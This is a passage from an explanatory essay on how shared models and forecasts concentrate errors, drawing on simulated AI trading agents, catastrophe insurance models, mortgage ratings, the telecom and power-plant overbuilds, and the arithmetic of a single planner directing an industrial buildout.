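Yet moving from independent opinions to a single provider did not increase market-wide selling. An agent usually sells one stock to buy another it prefers, so shared opinions push clients into the same stocks without making them leave the market together. When Kohli had the agents act more strongly on their opinions, extreme five-day price distortions in single stocks grew from 3.9% to about 4.9%, while the corresponding fall in the whole market stayed at about 1.9%.

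Market-wide selling came mainly from the risk checks. Half the agents reduced their clients' holdings when prices became more volatile, and 30% halved them after a loss of more than 15%. Because the agents used the same data and measured risk the same way, many sold at once. When agents managed 5% of the market, their trading pushed it down by at least 1.4% in the worst 1% of five-day periods. The fall was about 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as with a traditional automated adviser that held the same opinions but reviewed each client once a month, with different clients reviewed on different days. This ratio is uncertain because it comes from only three runs of the simulation at each market share.

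The number of providers mattered when only one of them made a mistake. Kohli gave the agents a falsely pessimistic signal for five days. The market fell by about 1.05% when the signal reached only the dominant provider's clients, but by 0.19% when it reached only the clients of one of ten equal providers. When the signal reached every provider, the market fell by about 1.2% however many providers there were.

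Kohli also added the agents to replays of past crashes. With 10% of the market, they deepened the fast crash of 2020 by nearly 9 percentage points, from a fall of about 40%. In the slower decline of 2008, they made the final low slightly shallower, because they had sold early and begun buying again before the market reached it. The speed of a decline therefore matters as well as the agents' similarity. The remedies that reduced market-wide selling in the simulation changed the selling rules, not the models.

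The paper is a preprint by one independent researcher, and its market has no investors who anticipate the agents' trades and bet against them. Such investors could calm the market or make the falls worse. The distinction between crowding and synchronised selling is more reliable than the exact numbers, because it follows from how the two kinds of trade work.

Writing for the European Central Bank (ECB) in *The rise of artificial intelligence*, Leitner, Singh and colleagues (2024) also warned that widespread use of AI might increase herding and make markets more correlated. In November 2026, the ECB published *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry and the real economy*. According to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability*, the paper found that reliance on a few AI providers could expose banks and asset managers to the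 same risks even if they used AI for different tasks. It called for better data on the use of AI and stronger oversight of critical providers. Both papers warn about what could happen, and the lack of data is one reason nobody can yet say how likely it is.

### What carries over to factories

In industry, orders, queues and input prices can play the role that share prices play in trading. Suppose data-centre builders order 10% more transformers than usual because they all believe the same forecast. The makers can't expand immediately, so the waiting time grows. Builders then order earlier to secure their place in the queue, which makes it longer. If every 10 extra orders lead builders to bring forward another 5, the loop gain is 0.5 and orders end up 20% above normal. A builder that never saw the forecast would also order early, because it faces the same queue.

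Copying could add to this if firms treated their competitors' orders as evidence of demand. A shared planner might make a similar error on its own. Meng and Chen's models include AI systems that learn from prices their own trades have moved. A planner that forecasts demand from order books would also learn partly from its own orders, unless its designers excluded them.

Kohli's finding that shared opinions don't cause market-wide selling probably doesn't apply to forecasts of total demand. The opinions in that simulation were mostly about which stocks to prefer, so purchases of one stock offset sales of another. Similarly, firms that use a shared model to choose between two suppliers could crowd one of them without changing total orders. But if every firm expects demand for 100 data centres when customers want only 70, every forecast is too high and nothing offsets the errors. This is closer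 to the false signal that reached every provider at once.

The biggest difference between trading and industrial planning is speed. A fund can sell its shares in minutes, but nobody can sell a half-built chip plant that quickly, and a lender may need months to take it over. Managers have time to question a sudden change in the plan, so a collapse within days is unlikely. The danger in a buildout comes earlier, while firms are still placing orders and everything seems to confirm the forecast.

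Mistakes in industrial planning also take longer to correct because industry moves more slowly than trading. Khandani and Lo suspect that if the funds of August 2007 had held assets that were hard to trade, they would have lost more and recovered much more slowly. The recovery also depended on the shares still being worth about as much as they were a week earlier. When a firm builds a plant for customers who never appear, a new owner can buy it cheaply, but the plant stays idle until demand grows or someone finds another use for it. Firms may not discover the mistake until the plants open, and by then they may have ordered several more years of capacity based on the same forecast.

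## What happened when insurers, lenders and builders relied on one model or forecast?

Insurers that cover hurricanes and earthquakes also wait years to find out whether a forecast was right, because the events that would test it are rare. In Bermuda, a centre of this business, nearly all of these insurers use forecasting models from two companies.

A catastrophe model estimates how much such events could cost an insurer. The insurer enters the address, insured value and policy terms of each building it covers. The software simulates a large number of events, estimates how hard each would hit each building, and calculates what the insurer would have to pay. It then produces a curve showing the chance of losing more than any given amount in a year. Insurers use this curve to set prices, limit how much they cover in one region, and decide how much capital to hold.

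### Two vendors in Bermuda

Bermuda has the world's third-largest market for reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, according to *Catastrophe Risk in Bermuda* (Bermuda Monetary Authority, 2016). The authority, which regulates the reinsurers there, asks firms each year whose models they use. *A simulation of the insurance industry* (Heinrich, Sabuco and Farmer, 2019) compiles the answers for 2011 to 2017, and *Catastrophe Risk Modelling 2024 Report* (Bermuda Monetary Authority, 2025) covers 2020 to 2024. The main vendors are RMS (Risk Management Solutions) and AIR Worldwide.

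| Share of insurers using | 2011 | 2017 | 2020 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMS only | 33.3% | 40.5% | 34.3% | 27.3% | 36.7% |
| AIR only | 6.1% | 18.9% | 37.1% | 42.4% | 50.0% |
| One vendor only (total) | 39.4% | 59.4% | 71.4% | 69.7% | 86.7% |
| More than one vendor | 60.6% | 40.5% | 28.6% | 30.3% | 13.3% |

The share of firms using one vendor has risen unevenly. It was 66% in 2021 and 83% in 2022, then fell to 70% before reaching its 2024 level. These percentages are consistent with a sample of only 30 to 40 firms, in which a single firm changing its practice moves the share by about three points. The increase since 2011 is too large to explain that way. In 2011, 21% of firms used three vendors, and by 2017 none did.

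These figures probably overstate how alike the firms' final estimates are. In 2024, 41% of insurers also had their own model, often for unusual risks that the vendors don't cover. Insurers raise the vendor's loss estimate to allow for rising claims costs and perils that the model may miss. The average increase was 11.9% in 2024, up from 6.6% in 2020.

Firms that use different vendors can still share an assumption. About 74% of insurers estimated hurricane losses using the higher storm frequency associated with the current warm phase of the North Atlantic, while the rest used a long-term average. If the warm phase ended, or mattered less than most insurers believe, the estimates based on it would be too high, whichever vendor the insurer used.

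The Bermuda Monetary Authority warns that if vendor models underestimate losses, capital could fall across the industry. It calculates that the average loss in the worst 1% of years, after reinsurance, would use up 29.5% of insurers' capital. If the true loss were twice as large, it would use up about 59%. The average firm would survive that, but firms with thinner buffers might not, and all of them would need new capital at the same time.

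### When RMS revised its hurricane model

In February 2011, RMS released a new version of its US hurricane model, which raised estimated losses by between 20% and 100% for the portfolios RMS analysed, according to PropertyCasualty360's *RMS Cat Model Revision Ignites a Windstorm* (2011). About 94% of the insurers in that year's Bermuda survey used RMS, alone or with another vendor. These firms had all been relying on figures that were far too low if the new estimates were right, and every customer that adopted the new version would overestimate its losses if the old ones were closer to the truth.

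Insurance Journal's *P/C Insurers Cautious About Adopting New RMS Hurricane Model* (2011) reported that insurers were in no rush to adopt the new version, and that some people in the industry thought it had shaken confidence in catastrophe models generally. Reinsurers went further by combining several models, developing their own and generally not using the new RMS version with all its settings switched on, according to the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter (2012). By January 2012, when many reinsurance contracts come up for renewal, the revision had affected prices less than people expected, the president of an industry institute said in PropertyCasualty360's *RMS Version 11.0 Impact on Jan. 1 Renewal Rates Noticeable* (2012).

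The revision had a clearer effect on catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a specified disaster happens. Fewer companies issued them while the market adjusted to the new estimates, and many deals moved from RMS to other modelling firms, according to Artemis' *AIR Worldwide dominates catastrophe bond risk modelling in 2011*.

A change of up to 100% in the most widely used model therefore did not produce an equal change in everyone's decisions, because people with other information decided the terms of the contracts. They also knew exactly when and by how much the model had changed, which they would not know with a hidden error. They would have had less power to resist the change if RMS had set the prices itself.

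### A simulated insurance industry

No hurricane has yet bankrupted a large part of the insurance industry because of a fault in one vendor's model. To study what might happen, Heinrich and colleagues simulated an industry with 20,000 insurable properties, split equally among four regions. A catastrophe strikes each region every 33 years on average and destroys between a quarter and all of the insured value there. Customers buy insurance, insurers buy reinsurance or issue catastrophe bonds, and shareholders receive part of the profits. New firms occasionally enter, while others go bankrupt or leave because they can't find enough business.

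Every firm relies on one risk model to judge whether it can afford another contract. The firm uses the model to estimate the loss from a catastrophe so severe that only one in 200 would be worse, and holds at least twice that amount in capital. Each model is wrong by a factor of two, underestimating the risk in one region and overestimating it in the other three.

The researchers compared four versions of this industry. In the first, every firm uses the same model and underestimates the risk in the same region. In the others, firms divide equally among two, three or four models, each of which underestimates the risk in a different region. The models are equally accurate, so any difference in the results comes only from the number of models in use. They ran each version 400 times, for 4,000 months per run, with the same catastrophes in each version, and discarded the first 1,200 months of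 each run.

| Episodes in which over 10% of firms failed | One model | Two models | Three models | Four models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard version | 4,212 | 3,013 | 1,981 | 1,561 |
| No reinsurance | 4,385 | 2,453 | 1,686 | 1,229 |
| Half the safety margin | 22,486 | 16,137 | 12,419 | 10,323 |

Going from one model to four cut the number of large failures by 63%, although the number of episodes with at least one bankruptcy hardly changed. With one model, every firm is short of capital when a catastrophe hits the underestimated region. With four, firms are short just as often on average, but a catastrophe in any region leaves about a quarter of them short.

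The benefit for customers was less clear. The industry with one model left fewer claims unpaid in total because it insured fewer properties, but its worst episodes of unpaid claims were larger. About 6,000 properties were uninsured with one model. In a later summary, Heinrich, Farmer and Sabuco report that using four models halved that number, raised available capital by 50% and allowed about 20% more insurers to survive.

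Reinsurance added cascading failures to the errors insurers shared, because when a reinsurer fails, the insurers that relied on it may fail too. When the industry used two or more models, large failures were 17% to 27% more common with reinsurance than without it. A real cascade of this kind followed the Piper Alpha oil-rig disaster of 1988. Reinsurers at Lloyd's of London had reinsured one another so many times that some were exposed to the same loss in several layers without realising it.

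The size of the safety margin mattered more than the number of models. An industry with four models and half the safety margin had more than twice as many large failures as an industry with one model and the full margin. This is probably because, when a model puts the risk at half its true size, a firm with a safety margin of two still has roughly enough capital, while a firm with no margin has only half of what it needs.

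The simulation probably exaggerates the value of model variety, because no two of its models underestimate the same region. This makes the correlation between any two models' errors across the four regions −1/3. Real vendors fit their models to many of the same historical storms, so their errors are more likely to be positively correlated. Heinrich and colleagues call their simulated industry "an entirely hypothetical world" and acknowledge that its firms go bankrupt too often, because they hold only enough capital for one catastrophe at a time. The insurer MS Amlin paid for the research. The simulation is good evidence that a shared error concentrates failures, but regulators can't use it to estimate how many bankruptcies a second vendor would prevent in Bermuda.

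### Why did insurers converge?

Amlin had earlier worked with the University of Oxford on a 2015 white paper about the same danger, *Systemic Risk of Modelling in Insurance*, by the Systemic Risk of Modelling Working Party. Its contributors included insurers, brokers, academics, a Bank of England official and employees of RMS and AIR. They attribute the convergence partly to the cost of building a model, which leads most insurers to license one instead. These insurers then have less reason to employ people who could build or criticise a model, and the few remaining vendors gain more authority than the quality of their models justifies.

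Regulation can add to the pressure. Under the European Union's Solvency II rules, an insurer may calculate its required capital with its own internal model if the regulator approves it. The working party feared that regulators would look most closely at models with unexpected results and that insurers would struggle to document unusual expert judgements. As with planning software, managers may also want protection from blame, and consultants' surveys show them which assumptions their competitors use.

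Regulators and modellers disagree about the effect of the rules. The head of Oasis, an open-source platform for catastrophe models, says that the cost of getting several models approved has made it more common to rely on just one (Cundy, *Regulators should encourage cat model diversity, says Oxford University study*). The European insurance regulator rejects this and says supervisors should consider the quality of models as well as their number. The Bermuda figures can't settle the question, because reliance on one vendor was already rising before Solvency II took effect in 2016.

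Vendors' models also miss the same risks because vendors build them where customers already have business. The Systemic Risk of Modelling Working Party cites the 2011 floods in Thailand, which hit many industrial estates built on former rice fields. Thailand made about a quarter of the world's hard drives, and factories elsewhere lost production when supplies stopped. Catastrophe models didn't include this kind of loss, called contingent business interruption. Lloyd's estimated its bill for the floods at £1.4 billion. Switching vendors would not have helped an insurer if no vendor had modelled the loss.

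The white paper offers expert judgement and does not measure what would have happened with more vendors. It also describes an obstacle to variety, seen in a 1986 software experiment in which programmers working independently from the same specification made similar mistakes in the same places.

### Mortgage ratings before 2008

The Systemic Risk of Modelling Working Party regards the 2007–2008 financial crisis as an earlier example of the same problem. It says the whole mortgage-backed securities industry used more or less the same models because credit rating agencies had "institutionalised" them.

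To make such a security, a bank pools thousands of mortgages and sells investors slices of the income. The junior slices take the first losses, and the senior slice loses money only after the junior slices are wiped out. An agency that rates the senior slice has to estimate how often borrowers will default and how likely they are to default together. Before 2007, the agencies relied mainly on data from decades when house prices had fallen in some American regions but not across the whole country.

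A hypothetical example shows how much depends on those estimates. Suppose a pool contains mortgages from ten regions, and the senior slice loses money only if the mortgages fail in at least four of them. If the regions are independent and each has an estimated 5% chance of failing, the senior slice has a 0.1% chance of a loss. If the true chance for each region is 15%, three times the estimate, the senior slice has a 5% chance of a loss, nearly 50 times the estimate.

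An error about correlation can do almost as much harm. Suppose each region's chance of failing is still 5% on average, but there is a 5% chance of a nationwide fall in house prices, which would give every region a 50% chance of failing. The senior slice then has about a 4% chance of a loss, 40 times the original estimate.

An agency that uses one method to rate thousands of securities repeats any error in that method across all of them. Banks then pooled the riskier slices of many securities into new ones, called collateralised debt obligations. The agencies gave top ratings to the senior slices of these too, using a second calculation that depended on the first. According to the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's 2011 report, Moody's gave its highest rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities from 2000 to 2007. It later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities given that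 rating in 2006.

The same optimistic estimate that persuaded banks to hold highly rated securities also left the banks with less capital to absorb the loss, because regulators required less capital against those securities. For a time, the ratings also helped to keep defaults low, which seemed to support the ratings. They made mortgages easier to finance, which pushed up house prices, and a borrower who can sell a house at a profit rarely defaults. According to the white paper, the rating models contributed in this way to a bubble that made the underlying risk worse.

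Shared ratings can explain why investors around the world held so many of the same overpriced securities, but other causes enlarged and spread the losses. Lenders made loans without checking borrowers' incomes, and some borrowers and brokers lied. The banks that created the securities paid the agencies for the ratings, which gave the agencies a commercial reason to be lenient. Lehman Brothers and other firms had financed long-term assets with short-term loans, so they ran out of cash when lenders stopped renewing the loans. Many institutions then sold at the same time, as the quantitative funds did in 2007. More accurate ratings would have reduced the initial error, but financing long-term assets with short-term loans would still have been unsafe.

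### Internet traffic that doubled every 100 days

In the late 1990s, American telecommunications companies laid long-distance fibre-optic cable based on a mistaken forecast of internet traffic. Many people believed that traffic was doubling every three or four months.

The belief had once been roughly true. From the end of 1994 to the end of 1996, traffic on the main US networks grew about a hundredfold, doubling about every 110 days. It then went back to doubling about once a year. In *Internet growth*, Odlyzko, who worked at AT&T's research laboratory, contrasts this slower rate with the faster one that even serious observers repeated, including Reed Hundt, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, who wrote that data traffic had doubled every 90 days in 1999.

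Traffic that doubled every 100 days would grow more than twelvefold in a year and nearly 2,000-fold in three. US networks actually carried between 2,500 and 4,000 terabytes in December 1997 and between 20,000 and 35,000 in December 2000, roughly an eightfold increase.

Much of the claim's authority came from a US Department of Commerce report of April 1998. Odlyzko (2010), in *off-topic*, a message to a mailing list for network engineers, traced the figure back through that report. The department credited UUNET, a large network company that belonged to WorldCom for most of this period, and cited a paper by another company, Inktomi, that attributed the claim to UUNET's Mike O'Dell. TaoSecurity's *Words Matter* (2003), a blog post, instead identifies the department's source as a telephone interview with someone at a market-research company. In both accounts the department had the figure second-hand,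 yet officials repeated it in many speeches.

The figure may also have changed meaning as people repeated it. Odlyzko found that O'Dell and his colleague John Sidgmore had mostly been talking about the capacity of UUNET's own network, not traffic on the whole internet. In the same *off-topic* discussion, Yu (2010) remembered it as a figure for UUNET's traffic over a limited period, and argued that an inaccurate prediction from such data was not necessarily a deliberate deception. Either way, it was a poor forecast for a whole industry, because a fast-growing company's network can expand much faster than the market, and a company may add capacity long before it has traffic to fill it.

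The figure was hard to check. According to slides by CAIDA, a research group that measures the internet, there had been no real traffic data since 1995, when the government-funded network closed. During the buildout, a researcher published the slower, more accurate growth rate in 1998 and again in 2000, according to Techdirt's *The Internet Was Never Growing So Fast*, but many people treated the faster rate as fact and based other predictions on it.

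When the buildout ended in 2001, most of the new fibre was unused. Common estimates at the time put the share in use at around 5% or less. These figures exaggerate the waste, because most of the cost is in digging the trench and spare strands add little to it. Engineers had also found ways to send far more data through each strand, so even a correct traffic forecast would have left fibre idle. But the financial losses were real. Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide network, went bankrupt in January 2002, and WorldCom followed in July.

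It is hard to say how much of this was due to the forecast. Odlyzko (2010) asked people in the industry what they had believed, and reported in the same message, *question about Internet traffic growth rates during the bubble years*, that different people had understood the claim in very different ways. So the forecast was not a common input in the way a vendor's model is.

Rivalry could have produced a glut even without the traffic claim. If ten companies each build enough for a fifth of the market, they build twice what it needs, even if they all forecast the total correctly. A 1996 law had opened telephone markets to new competitors, investors were eager to finance them, and equipment makers lent customers money to buy their products. WorldCom overstated its profits by billions of dollars, which made its business look better to rivals and investors than it was. The traffic claim probably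 helped justify decisions that many companies already had other reasons to make.

### Power plants for demand that slowed

American electric utilities made a similar mistake in the 1970s with much better data. From the 1950s until 1973, electricity use grew by about 7% a year or more, so it doubled roughly every decade. A large coal or nuclear plant could take ten years to plan and build. Utilities therefore had to order in the early 1970s the plants they expected to need in the early 1980s, and most assumed that demand would keep growing at the old rate.

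After the oil crisis of 1973, higher prices and a slower economy cut growth in electricity use to between 2% and 3% a year over the next decade. A utility that planned for 7% growth expected demand to nearly double in ten years. At 2.5%, demand grew by only 28%, so a utility that built everything it planned would have ended up with about 50% more capacity than it needed.

Most utilities didn't complete their plans, and they cancelled more than 100 nuclear reactors, including all those ordered between 1974 and the end of the decade. They had already spent large sums building some of the cancelled reactors. Utilities still finished enough plants that their capacity exceeded peak demand by more than 30% in the early 1980s, when a normal target was 15% to 20%. Demand eventually grew enough to need many of these plants, but customers and shareholders paid for them in the meantime.

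The clearest case of reliance on one forecast came from the Pacific Northwest. In 1976, the Bonneville Power Administration, the federal agency that supplied most of the region's public utilities, warned that from 1983 it would be unable to meet the growth in their demand. Eighty-eight utilities then agreed to share the cost of two new reactors. The Washington Public Power Supply System, which had already begun three others, was to build them. It finished only one of the five. In 1983, it defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds for the two new reactors, then the largest municipal bond default in American history.

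Elsewhere, each utility usually made its own forecast, but their errors were still highly correlated because they had all seen the same steady growth, used similar methods and failed to foresee the oil crisis. Buying forecasts from different suppliers would have made little difference unless one of them had considered how customers would respond to higher prices.

The mistaken forecast explains much of the excess capacity but only part of the financial loss. High inflation and interest rates made every year of construction more expensive, and regulators imposed new safety requirements, especially after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979. Some reactors would have become uneconomic even if demand had kept growing at 7%. State regulators usually let utilities earn a return on the money they invested in plants, so utilities had less reason to question a high forecast. When a utility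 raised its prices to pay for a plant, customers used less electricity, and demand fell even further below the original forecast.

### Are today's data-centre forecasts independent?

Utilities again expect demand to rise rapidly, this time because of data centres. Several organisations publish forecasts, but many of these rely on the same information. Developers tell utilities how much power they want, utilities include some of these requests in their forecasts, and regional grid operators combine the utilities' figures. Consultants and investment banks add their own estimates, which often start from the same announced projects. A match between a national forecast and the sum of the regional ones may therefore be weak evidence that either is right.

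The same project can also appear in more than one forecast. Suppose a developer plans one 500-megawatt campus and asks three utilities for a connection, intending to build wherever it can get power first. If each utility thinks the project has a 50% chance of going ahead in its area, each adds 250 megawatts to its forecast. Each forecast may look cautious to the utility that made it, but together they add up to 750 megawatts, although the developer will never use more than 500. A grid operator can't remove this upward bias by adding together forecasts from more utilities.

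Because of this possibility, Texas passed a law in 2025 that requires large new customers to disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state. By late that year, large customers, mostly data centres, had requested more than 200 gigawatts from the state's main grid operator, whose record demand was about 85 gigawatts. Utilities don't expect developers to build everything in such a queue, so they normally count only part of it in their forecasts. But a utility can't easily discount a duplicate request if the other one is in another state.

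Analysts can check the total against information from a different stage of the supply chain. In July 2025, the consultancy London Economics International compared regional US forecasts with the expected production of computer chips. It found that American data centres would need about 90% of the new chips available worldwide through 2030 to use the forecast power, although the US then accounted for less than half of demand. The consultancy was working for an environmental group with an interest in lower forecasts, and chip production could grow faster than it assumed. But the comparison doesn't depend on developers' requests, so it can reveal an error that another survey of utilities would repeat.

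The forecasts for the end of the decade aren't necessarily too high. A common source can also make forecasts too low, for instance if utilities all leave out projects that developers haven't yet announced. Duplicate requests are a stronger reason to distrust the agreement between forecasts than to doubt that demand will grow. Measuring the size of the error will take years of metered demand data.

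### No single planner was in command

In each completed case, people relied on evidence from a period that turned out to be a poor guide to later years. The agencies had data from decades without a nationwide fall in house prices, the telecoms figure fitted two exceptional years, and the utilities had seen twenty years of steady growth. The mortgage and telecoms buildups also hid the error for a time, because easy credit kept defaults low and companies took each other's construction as a sign of strong demand.

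The common source probably mattered most in mortgage ratings, where the same methods determined the value of thousands of securities and the size of banks' buffers. It mattered less in telecoms, where cheap finance and competition for the same customers could have produced a glut anyway. The power utilities made similar forecasts largely without sharing a model. In catastrophe insurance, the concentration is well documented, but the mass failure has so far happened only in a simulation.

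No single planner controlled any of these industries. Insurers could adjust or reject a vendor's estimate, investors could ignore a rating, and telecoms companies and utilities approved their own construction. The Pacific Northwest came closest to central planning, but even there the 88 utilities had to agree to join. The cases are therefore direct evidence about published forecasts and widely used models, but only indirect evidence about a planner with authority over a whole industry. Such a planner could have stopped ten telecoms companies from each building for a fifth of the market. But it would also have left no one able to do what the reinsurers did in 2011, when they compared the new model with others before deciding how much to rely on it.

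## How would one planner's error spread through every stage of a buildout?

A planner with authority over all five firms in the invented buildout could make at least four kinds of error. It could aim for the wrong number of data centres, use a wrong ratio at every stage, copy a faulty design to every plant, or set buffers too small because it is overconfident in its forecasts. All four are common-mode errors, but they grow at different speeds and stay hidden for different lengths of time. Nobody has yet built an industry this way, so the claims about the five firms are inferences from arithmetic and from how supply chains work.

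### A wrong target

If one planner aimed for 100 data centres when customers wanted 70, the plans for all five stages would still match, so comparing them would not reveal the error. The materials producer would refine enough copper for the planned transformers, and the component maker would build enough transformers for the planned power stations. Separate forecasts would probably disagree. If the chip plant planned for 75 data centres and the power supplier for 110, the builder would notice when it tried to sign contracts with both, and somebody would have to work out which figure was better. Matching plans save each stage from waiting for the others, but they also remove this warning.

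Only the builder sells to customers outside the buildout. The other four firms sell to one another and to the builder, so their order books stay full as long as construction continues. A manager at the component maker who looked at last year's sales would think the forecast was right, as telecoms companies did when they saw one another building.

Even the builder may see only part of the shortfall in demand. Suppose the firms in the buildout rent computing power to run their own expansion and take 60% of the space in the first data centres. If outside customers then rent 30% less than the planner forecast, only 12% of the space stands empty. If the firms take 80%, only 6% stands empty, which looks like an ordinary miss by a model with a 5% error. More space empties when construction ends and the firms need less computing. In the 60% case, if they give up half their space, the empty share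 rises from 12% to 42%. The firms' own share of demand would probably be highest in the later phases that Davidson and Hadshar describe, when robot factories build more robot factories.

Equipment makers face an even sharper drop, because they sell mainly to firms that are growing. If the stock of transformers grows by 20% a year and another 3% wear out, annual orders equal 23% of the stock. If growth slows to 10%, orders fall to 13% of the stock, a drop of more than 40%, although the industry is still expanding. This effect, which economists call the accelerator, also works in the other direction during a boom, when a small rise in the growth rate sharply increases orders.

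A physical limit can expose the error before customers do. If mines can supply copper for only 80 data centres, the industry overbuilds by 10 instead of 30. But the planner could easily mistake the shortage for a sign of strong demand, which would also raise copper prices and lengthen waiting times. It might then open more mines.

### Orders placed before the first results

If plants take four years to build and the planner starts a new round every year, it has committed to four rounds before the first one opens. How much capacity that involves depends on how fast the rounds grow:

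| Size of each year's round | Total committed after 2 years | After 4 years | After 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the year before | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 50% larger | 2.5 | 8.1 | 20.8 |
| Twice as large | 3 | 15 | 63 |

If rounds double in size every year, which is about the pace Binder expects for output in a fully automated economy, the planner has committed to 15 times the first round by the time that round opens. If the planner waits another year to make sure that weak demand isn't a temporary dip, the total reaches 31 times the first round.

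Not all of that capacity would be wasted. In the doubling case, more than half of the four-year total comes from the latest round, which is less than a year old, and firms can often cancel a plant cheaply before they pour the concrete. American utilities did this with many of their planned reactors, though not always cheaply.

Faster construction would not necessarily reduce the number of rounds at risk, which depends on the building time divided by the interval between rounds. If AI cut building time from four years to one but the planner also started a new round every three months, it would still commit to four rounds before the first result came in.

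### A wrong ratio at every stage

To turn a target into orders, the planner needs ratios, such as the copper in each transformer or the hours of work in each installation. One of the most important is yield, the share of units a plant starts making that turn out usable.

A yield error compounds when each step works on the output of the step before. In a buildout, one such chain runs from silicon crystals to wafers, processors, circuit boards and finished servers. If the planner assumes a yield of 90% at each of these five steps but the true figure is 80%, it will start enough material for 100/0.9⁵, or about 169, servers in order to finish 100. The chain will then produce only 169 × 0.8⁵, or about 55.

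| Step | Planned output | Actual output | Capacity in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon crystals | 152 | 135 | 100% |
| Wafers | 137 | 108 | 89% |
| Processors | 123 | 87 | 79% |
| Circuit boards | 111 | 69 | 70% |
| Servers | 100 | 55 | 62% |

Final output is (0.8/0.9)⁵, or about 55% of the plan. If only one step had the wrong yield, it would be 89%. With ten steps and the same error at each, it would be 31%.

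At the true yields, every plant in the table is too small to produce 100 servers. The server factory would have to be 12.5% larger, and the crystal plant 80% larger, because it has to make up for the losses at all five steps. Managers could easily misdiagnose the problem, because the server factory has the most idle capacity and so looks too large, although its yield is no worse than any other plant's. They would discover a low yield within weeks of opening a plant, much sooner than they would discover a wrong target, but by then the planner would have assumed the same 90% yield when sizing the plants still under construction.

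With separate planners, some of these errors would cancel. A wafer plant that wastes less than expected can partly make up for a crystal plant that wastes more, though spare transformers can't replace missing chips. Suppose the true yield at each of five steps is equally likely to be 80% or 100%, while every planner assumes 90%. If the true yields are independent, all five are 80% only one time in 32, and output falls below 70% of plan 19% of the time. If one fact determines the yield everywhere, such as how well a new production method works, output falls to 55% of plan half the time.

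The errors only partly cancel because each plant can process only as much as its planner designed it for. A good yield early in the line produces extra material that later plants can't use. Across all 32 combinations, this limit brings average output to about 87% of plan, even though the assumed yields were right on average.

For small errors, the formula from the transformer example gives the general pattern. There, the industry's error was the average of the firms' errors, but along a production line the errors add up. If each of n ratios has an error with standard deviation s, and each pair of errors has correlation ρ, the error in final output is roughly:

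s√(n(1 + (n−1)ρ))

If the errors are fully shared (ρ = 1), the total error is ns, so it grows in proportion to the number of stages. If they are independent (ρ = 0), the total is s√n. With a 5% error in each ratio, the total error over five stages is about 25% when the errors are shared and 11% when they are independent. Over ten stages, it is about 50% and 16%. A correlation of 0.3 gives a total error of 17% over five stages and 30% over ten.

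The error doesn't compound across parallel branches. The builder buys processors, transformers and power from different suppliers, and if each delivers 11% less than planned, the builder can complete 11% fewer data centres, not 30% fewer. The total shortfall therefore depends on the length of the longest chain of suppliers, not on the number of firms in the buildout.

### One design in every plant

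A shared planner would probably find one good plant design and repeat it, since copying saves engineering work. Suppose the buildout has 40 plants and any new design has a 5% chance of a serious flaw. With 40 independent designs, two plants have a flaw on average, and the chance that ten or more do is about 1 in 50,000. If all 40 plants share one design, the average is still two, but the chance that every plant has the flaw is 1 in 20.

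With only one design to check, the planner could test it more thoroughly. If testing cut the chance of a flaw to 1%, the average number of faulty plants would fall from two to 0.4, but there would still be a 1 in 100 chance of losing all 40 plants together. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on whether the industry could cope without them.

A failure is harder to cope with when the same part is used at several stages. If the crystal plant, the transformer works and the power stations all use one type of motor controller, a flaw in that controller may also stop the factory that makes replacements. Common-mode failures can also look like a cascade. If the power stations and the chip plant stop in the same week, people may blame the chip plant's failure on the loss of power and miss the flaw in its own equipment.

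A flaw that takes three years of wear to appear would show up first in the oldest plants, which gives some warning before the newer ones fail. But the planner will have kept copying the design for those three years, and if construction doubles annually, most of the plants with the flaw will have been built in that time.

### Buffers sized by an overconfident model

A planner decides how much spare stock and capacity to hold by estimating how wrong its forecast could be. If it underestimates its own error, it makes every buffer too small.

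Suppose the planner calculates that its forecasts have an error of 5%, when the real figure is 10%. It sets the buffers at about 8% so that each stage has enough in 19 years out of 20. With the larger error, each of these buffers runs out about one year in five. Even if shortages at the five stages are independent, at least one stage runs short in 68% of years, compared with the 23% the planner calculates.

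A buffer can also hide another error for a time. If a plant's output is 11% below plan and it has stock equal to 8% of a year's production, it can fill its orders for about nine months before customers notice a shortfall. By then, the planner may have committed to another round of plants.

The buffer error is especially dangerous because it is likely to occur with one of the others. A model trained on data from too few plants may get the yield wrong and also underestimate the uncertainty in that figure, so it plans too little spare stock. Separate planners can be overconfident too, but if some are more cautious than others, part of the industry still has stock when the rest runs out.

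### Do errors at single stages average out?

If five separate planners replaced the shared one, each stage would have its own errors. Economists have similarly asked whether a setback in one industry matters to a whole economy with many others. The traditional answer was that independent setbacks average out, so with n industries the variation in total output shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, as it did for the twenty transformer makers.

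Acemoglu, Carvalho and colleagues showed in *The Network Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations* (2012) that whether setbacks in different industries average out depends on who supplies whom. They average out at the usual rate if no industry is a much more important supplier than the others. If one industry supplies all the rest, they don't average out however many industries there are, because trouble at that supplier affects everyone. An industry can also be important indirectly. A firm that makes machine tools only for chip plants has few customers, but many industries depend on those plants.

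In November 2008, Ford's chief executive asked the US Senate to give emergency support to his company's rivals, General Motors and Chrysler. He argued that the collapse of either one could disrupt Ford's production within days or even hours, because the three companies shared so many suppliers and dealers. Acemoglu and colleagues use this example to introduce "cascade effects".

"The Network Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations" examined the supply links between 474 US industries in 1997 and found that a small number of them supplied a disproportionate share of the others' inputs. Based on the indirect links, it calculated that as the number of industries, n, grows, variation in total output shrinks more slowly than 1/n^0.15. Quadrupling the number of industries would therefore reduce the variation by at most about 19%, compared with half in an economy where no supplier dominates. This is a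 theoretical result applied to a real supply network, not a measurement of how past failures spread.

In the invented buildout, power comes closest to being an industry that supplies all the others. If each firm had its own planner, the power supplier's forecasting error would stay out of the other firms' plans, but those firms could still run short of electricity. A shared planner could also make the same error in every industry. The theory assumes that setbacks in different industries are independent. A shared error would break that assumption, so it would not average out even in an economy where no supplier dominated.

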